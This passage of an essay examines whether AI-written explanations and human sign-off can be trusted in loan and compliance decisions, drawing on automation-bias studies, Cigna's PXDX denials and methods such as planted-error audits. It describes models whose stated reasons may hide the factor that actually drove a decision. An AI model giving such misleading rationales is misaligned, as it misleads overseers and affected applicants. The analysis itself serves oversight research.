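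This is good evidence that written reasoning reveals complicated work, such as tracing a payment through four companies. It is much less relevant to the loan applications, because a model can detect an applicant's religion without writing out its reasoning. Recent models also solve more problems without visible reasoning, so METR's argument applies to fewer tasks.

### People misreport their reasons too

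In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described a similar failure in people. They asked shoppers to pick the best of four identical pairs of stockings. About 40 per cent chose the pair on the far right and 12 per cent the pair on the far left. No shopper mentioned the position, and when the researchers asked about it, almost all denied that it had affected them. A loan officer explaining a refusal may also sincerely give the wrong reason.

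Courts mostly review officials' decisions without knowing what went on in their heads. In *United States v. Morgan* (1941), the U.S. Supreme Court said that lawyers should not have questioned the secretary of agriculture about how he had reached his decision. As in *Chenery*, a court tests the reasons that the agency gave. On this view, a machine's reasons need only be good and checkable. For example, the bank's agent wrote that the sender of the money no longer existed. A reviewer can check the company register and find that this is wrong, regardless of how the agent came to write it.

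I think of no better defence of machine-written reasons, but it covers only part of what the law wants.

 

In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the same court rejected the government's stated reason for adding a citizenship question to the census because it seemed "contrived". Discrimination cases also require deciding whether religion made a difference, which is again the causal question. Each of the two loan letters would pass a check against the evidence, and a reviewer would see the problem only by comparing them. Machine-written reasons are therefore most useful where a decision depends on facts or a clear rule, and least useful where it depends on how much weight to give a fact.

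For those judgements, a bank can remove the sentence about religion and run the application through the model again, which it cannot do with a loan officer. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to test explanations. Google's Gemma 3 misread a short piece of code in 26 of 30 runs, apparently because it relied on two misleading names, "max" and "min". When the researchers changed the names to "a" and "b", it made the error in one run of 30. Such an investigation costs about one or two dollars, which is cheap for a disputed loan. Three tools that read a model's internal activity did not help another AI model predict the results of such tests, so they are not yet a substitute for running them.

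### Do reviewers catch wrong advice?

If an AI system's reasoning may mislead, the manager who approves its output matters more. Psychologists use the term automation bias for people's tendency to rely too much on automated advice. It leads them to follow wrong advice or miss problems the system did not flag.

In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts judged whether tumour cells made up more or less than 25 per cent of a tissue sample, first alone and then with AI advice. In 560 assessments, they switched to the AI's side of the threshold 67 times. Of these switches, 29 corrected a mistake and 38 replaced a correct judgement with a wrong one. Those 38 are about 7 per cent of all assessments, but the experts must have followed a larger share of the AI's wrong advice, because the AI was often right. Time pressure did not make switches to a wrong judgement more frequent, though it appeared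 to make the resulting errors larger.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy with the general public. Participants followed wrong advice in between 3.9 and 9.0 per cent of the results, depending on the group. Because participants always received a recommendation, the experiment could not measure missed problems, which are the more worrying error for a bank whose agent closes alerts.

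The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI system. They corrected fewer wrong suggestions when correcting them took extra work or when they viewed AI favourably.

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine asked online workers to do tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a stranger would reoffend. Experts doing tasks close to their real jobs showed much weaker bias or none. These results are encouraging for experienced compliance managers who have time to look at each case.

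Showing reviewers the model's reasoning may not help. According to research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), explanations can increase over-reliance, but they can also reduce it when checking the answer is easier than working it out from scratch. A link to the register page therefore probably helps a manager more than a fluent paragraph about the page. The type of explanation also matters. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports that explanations dealing with fairness were beneficial in simulated parole decisions.

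### Cigna's 1.2 seconds a case

Experiments do not give participants workloads as large as 60,000 cases a month. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on PXDX, a system at the American health insurer Cigna. It used a list of approved tests for each illness, not a language model. If a claim did not match the list, the software marked it for denial and a company doctor signed off on the denial.

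Internal documents showed that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One former employee said it takes "all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time." Many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds, but former employees said the doctors did not see patient records.

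Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, received a signed letter saying that his $350 vitamin D test was not medically necessary, although it had found a deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial, and Cigna paid only after an independent reviewer overruled it. Few patients go that far, and Cigna estimated that 5 per cent would appeal.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had created the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and that it was incorrect to say its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It added that the reviews do not deny anyone care because they take place after treatment. It declined to give further details. According to The Hospitalist, members later sued the company in California, alleging that it had failed to review claims thoroughly and fairly.

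A decision record from PXDX would look complete because it would contain a doctor's name, a date and a medical reason, but the timing data showed that it was not.

### Who takes the blame

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), by the American scholar Ben Green, surveys 41 such policies and finds two flaws. People mostly cannot do the oversight that the policies expect, and the promise of a human check reassures the public and lets agencies adopt faulty algorithms. Green proposes requiring an agency to show that an algorithm is appropriate, and that evidence supports the planned human oversight, before adopting it. The public would then review the agency's case.

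The studies of experts suggest that Green's first point is too sweeping, since some people resist bad advice in their own field. His demand for evidence is still sound. For example, the AI Act's oversight article requires that overseers be able to override a system, but sets no minimum share of errors they must catch.

A weak check can also harm the person who performs it. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) argues that when a system fails, the nearest human often takes the blame despite having had little control over it, which protects the system and its designers. The title refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

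Her main example is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, and the operators, who thought there was too much water, shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error. The operators did make the accident worse, but managers had ignored recurring problems with the filters, and the designers had left out the reading the operators needed.

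It was fair to hold the lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* responsible for what they signed, because they could have looked up their cases in a few minutes. Blame is harder to justify when the signer lacks the time, the information or the authority to refuse. Cigna's doctors could presumably have opened a file, but the company sent them monthly scorecards of how many cases they had cleared. Whoever designed that routine should share responsibility for it with the doctors.

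### How to measure a review

Time spent is the easiest measure because software can record it automatically. A very short time is strong evidence that nobody read the file, but a long time proves little, since a reviewer can leave a file open without reading it and has reason to if managers set a minimum. A log of the documents the reviewer opened is more informative, and would have given the FBI's auditors more information than the supervisors' signatures on Woods Files did.

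Override rates are harder to interpret, because a careful reviewer and a careless one can have the same rate. Suppose an AI system makes 1,000 recommendations, 50 of which are wrong, and each reviewer overrides 5 per cent of them. The careful reviewer overrides the 50 wrong ones, leaving no errors. The careless reviewer overrides 50 at random, of which on average 2.5 were wrong and 47.5 were right. About 95 of the final decisions are then wrong, almost twice as many as without review. A rate of zero may mean that the reviewer is not checking the recommendations or that the system is rarely wrong, and the organisation needs an independent estimate of the error rate to tell which.

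An organisation learns more if reviewers record their own judgement before they see the AI's. The pathology experiment could separate the 29 useful changes from the 38 harmful ones only because the experts had recorded their judgements first. *Trusting the Tool* notes that deciding first also reduces over-reliance. However, the reviewer then has to do the whole task, which removes much of the time saving, so a bank might ask for this in a random sample of cases.

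An organisation can test most directly whether reviewers catch mistakes by adding cases with known errors to their queue and counting how many they stop. Airport security services test X-ray screeners in a similar way, with software that inserts images of weapons into scans of real bags. The planted errors have to resemble real ones. Catching an absurd error, such as the squirrel spies Axon plants in police reports, shows only that an officer skimmed the report. A bank could plant a more realistic error, such as a recommendation based on the wrong company with a similar name. It should also plant omissions, such as a summary that leaves out the one document in the customer's favour.

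The test needs a fair number of cases, because a manager who catches all 20 planted errors might still miss up to about 14 per cent of such errors, at 95 per cent confidence. To bring that upper limit below 5 per cent, the manager would have to catch 59 out of 59. The bank must also remove every planted case before it affects a customer and keep it out of the genuine decision record. If the manager catches only 12 of 20, the bank can give him fewer cases to review or better information, and test him again.
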